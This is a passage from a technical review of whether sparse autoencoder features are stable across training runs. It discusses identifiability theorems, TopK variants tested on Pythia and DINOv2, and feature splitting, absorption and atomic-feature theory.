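Determining which features are active in a particular text requires a stable code as well as a stable dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore want both to be nearly identifiable across training runs, up to the order and signs of the atoms.

They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Suppose $k = 2$ and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), and two unit atoms in the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). One encoder can represent the point (2, 3) with the first pair, giving coefficients 2 and 3. Another can use the second pair, giving coefficients of about 0.75 and 2.98. Both encoders are continuous and exact, but their codes share no active atoms. The proof puts all the atoms in one $k$-dimensional subspace, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is likely. A real layer's activations fill many more than 40 dimensions,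 so such a dictionary would reconstruct them badly.

Their positive theorem rules out this failure with the restricted isometry condition for observed supports, at some level $\delta < 1$. The theorem also requires the following:

- For every atom, some two observed supports have only that atom in common, and any two atoms appear in some pair of disjoint supports.
- The coefficients on each support vary enough to fill all $k$ dimensions.
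- Activations are bounded, and each code has the best coefficients for its chosen atoms.
- The reconstruction error is below a fixed limit for every input.

If two autoencoders meet these conditions, their atoms and codes match up to order and sign, with an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The proof follows the theorems for exact data, matching subspaces first and then the atoms they share, but it allows for small errors.

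The limit on the reconstruction error is

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha + 2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the coefficients are. For $k = 40$, the limit cannot exceed about 0.7% of the length of the longest activation, however favourable $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are. The value of $\zeta$ that the proof supplies is so small that it pushes the limit below $10^{-33}$ of that length. The errors on Pythia are about 40%. The theorem therefore identifies conditions that matter but gives no guarantee for any autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on real activations.

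After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The proof needs the varied data points to share a support in the second autoencoder as well, and the assumption did not ensure this. They replaced the assumption with the condition that, on each support, the coefficients spread over a region of positive volume.

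Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK autoencoder in three steps. They first allowed negative coefficients, so that one atom can represent two opposite directions. They then added a penalty that pushes co-occurring atoms towards the isometry condition. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one that can correct its earlier choices.

They trained each version several times on three kinds of data: synthetic data from 4,096 random atoms, activations from Pythia-160M, and activations from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. The table compares pairs of runs. "Atoms" is the average cosine between matched atoms. "Supports" is the number of atoms active in both runs' codes for an input, divided by the number active in at least one.

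| Version | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: supports | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: supports | DINOv2: atoms | DINOv2: supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

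A score of 0.631 for supports means that two runs share about 31 of 40 active atoms, and a score of 0.375 means about 22.

On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder cut the squared reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001, and the runs agreed almost perfectly. This fits the argument that a single multiplication cannot find the right codes. The gain from negative coefficients is weaker evidence about real networks, because the synthetic codes had both signs by design.

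On real activations, the five-step encoder gave the least stable atoms and codes of the four versions, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but they say the dictionaries may also be too small. The activations may also not be sums of 40 atoms, in which case a more flexible encoder could reduce the error in many equally good ways, just as many dictionaries fit a round Gaussian cloud. The experiment cannot distinguish between these three explanations.

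The isometry penalty measures how far co-occurring atoms are from being perpendicular, and random atoms would score about 0.10. On Pythia it reduced the score from 0.183 to 0.114, as intended, but the runs' supports agreed less than before. Agreement rose from 0.398 to 0.472 when Nelson and colleagues computed codes from the learned dictionaries with a classical greedy search instead of using the trained encoders.

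Stability also made little difference when Nelson and colleagues tested how well the Pythia codes reveal known concepts, a common use of sparse autoencoders. All four versions had an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

### Recovery theorems for sparse data

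Some theorems concern whether an autoencoder finds the true features when the activations really come from sparse features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that, as the probability that a feature is inactive approaches 1, an autoencoder with enough atoms minimises its loss by using the true directions, provided that no two directions have a positive dot product.

The setting above is far from meeting either premise. At most $2n$ non-zero vectors in $n$ dimensions can have no positive dot products among them, so a 768-dimensional layer could hold at most 1,536 such features, not 4,096. Extreme sparsity means that almost every non-zero activation contains a single feature. For 99% of non-zero activations to contain only one of 4,096 independent features, each feature would have to be active about once in 200,000 inputs, and 98% of activations would contain no feature. With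 $k = 40$, the average atom is active about once in 100 inputs.

Wang and colleagues applied the usual uniqueness theory to a smaller ambiguity, the order of the atoms. During training, their ordered autoencoder reconstructs each activation from only the first $\ell$ atoms, with $\ell$ chosen at random. Early atoms take part in more reconstructions, so training should give them the most useful features. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best solution recovers the true atoms in order of frequency if the spark is large enough.

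The theorem cannot be right in general, because the loss depends on how much each atom contributes to the reconstruction, not only on how often it is active. Suppose one atom is active twice as often as another, but the rarer one has coefficients ten times as large. Leaving out the rarer atom then increases the loss 50 times as much, so the rarer atom should come first. Frequency gives the right order if all atoms have similar coefficients, as they do in Wang and colleagues' simulation.

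That simulation had 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. The average cosine with the true atoms was 0.81 for ordered autoencoders and 0.48 for ordinary TopK ones. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, ordered autoencoders agreed less between runs over all 4,096 atoms than Matryoshka autoencoders, a related design that trains nested groups of atoms. Among roughly the first thousand atoms, the ordered autoencoders agreed more.

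### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace a general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Dorrell gives the example of an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into atoms for its digits, its letters and another kind of character. In feature absorption, the general atom remains but doesn't respond in some cases where it should. For example, an atom for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because the atom for "lion" already includes that information.

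The usual learning objective would produce both phenomena even if networks did represent hierarchies, because at its optimum no atom is active only when another is. Dorrell derives this rule from a more general condition, without assuming that the data come from sparse features.

For two atoms at an angle $\theta$, the condition uses the rescaled coefficient $(c_2 - \bar{c}_2)/\bar{c}_2$, where $c_2$ is the coefficient of atom 2 and $\bar{c}_2$ is its average. The rescaled coefficient is −1 whenever atom 2 is inactive. Among the data points where atom 1 is inactive, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest rescaled coefficients.

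Suppose atom 2 stands for dogs and atom 1 for animals. Wherever "animal" is inactive, "dog" is inactive too, so every result is −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two atoms point in the same direction. If "dog" were sometimes active at normal strength without "animal", the range would extend above −1 and the pair could be stable.

Absorption probably does not explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with a smaller $k$ and longer training, whereas in their experiments both changes increased the overlap between runs. They found no absorption in their own autoencoders, although the available test was designed for a different part of the network. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. Dorrell shows that these optima would disappear in an ideal dictionary learning problem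 with at least $N(N+1)/2$ atoms for $N$ data points, which is about 500 billion atoms for a million activations.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that true features exist. They postulate that every representation is exactly a $K$-sparse sum of $M$ atoms with non-negative coefficients, and that the atoms satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry inequality. If every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with varied enough coefficients, the dictionary is unique. Any smaller dictionary that fits exactly must use at least $2K$ atoms on some input.

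Their main theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. Under further assumptions about the data, a nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ contains a close match for every atom that is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms of smaller ones and add rarer ones. This could explain why autoencoders vary even if true features exist.

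They also prove a version for hierarchies. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, the data determine the "dog" atom only up to adding a multiple of the "animal" atom. But under their assumptions, which include non-negative coefficients, all the possible versions of an atom are active on exactly the same inputs. A researcher can therefore identify when a feature is present, even though the data don't fully determine its direction and strength.

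Splitting then depends on how many atoms the autoencoder has for a group of related features. Suppose the true features are pet, dog and cat. With one atom, the autoencoder does best by learning a mixture that responds to all pets. With two, it does better by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom responds to all pets. With three, it can learn all three true features. The general pet feature should therefore disappear in medium-sized autoencoders and return in large ones.

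Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions for search and similar tasks. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of atoms matched. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

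The prediction about splitting also held in some cases. In one model, a dictionary of size 512 had an atom that responded to at least 88% of the test words from each of four groups, those starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At size 2,048, the closest equivalent responded to all the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words. At size 131,072, one atom again responded to at least 93% of each group. Raising $k$ for the smaller dictionaries removed the dip, so splitting may usually be caused by too small a $k$.

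These results are consistent with the theory but do not rule out other explanations. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees, so the theorem does not predict a share as high as 70%. Principal components are also a weak comparison, because they must be perpendicular and can change completely when the data change a little. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the internal layers of a language model, where most of the evidence of instability comes from.

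### Whether stable features are real

Seeds can disagree even if a layer has true features. If it has many more features than the dictionary has atoms, each run may find a different subset of the rarer ones. The share of matched atoms can also fall while their number grows. The 42% that Paulo and Belrose measured for 32,768 atoms is about 14,000 matches, and the 30% for 131,072 atoms is about 39,000, although the two figures come from different models. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the atoms are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

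Runs can also agree with one another without recovering the true atoms. Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs closely tracked agreement with the true atoms, but in that experiment the dictionary had the right size and the TopK autoencoder had the right $k$. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, ordinary TopK autoencoders had an average cosine of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true atoms, so the runs shared some of their mistakes. For ordered autoencoders, the average was 0.66 between runs and 0.81 with the true atoms. On real activations, only agreement between runs can be measured. In this simulation, it would have ranked the two designs correctly, but it would have overstated recovery for the ordinary autoencoders and understated it for the ordered ones.

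An objective that merges "animal" with "dog" will do so in every run. Dorrell's condition can be used to check for a related problem, atoms that suit only one data set. Real autoencoders satisfied the condition on their training data, but violated it more as the test data became less similar to it.

Retraining only the autoencoder leaves the network fixed, so a stricter test compares autoencoders trained on different networks. Their dictionary directions can't be compared directly, because the two networks' activations may differ by an invertible linear map or even in their number of dimensions. The codes can still be compared, because if one network's activations are $x$ and the other's are $Ax$, the dictionaries $D$ and $AD$ give the same codes.

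Peng and colleagues compared their two embedding models this way, by correlating the atoms' coefficients on the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 atoms (8%) had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches included atoms for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. The matches show that these features are not peculiar to one network, but the features may not be the variables that generated the text, since two models trained on similar text could share them for the same reason that two runs do.
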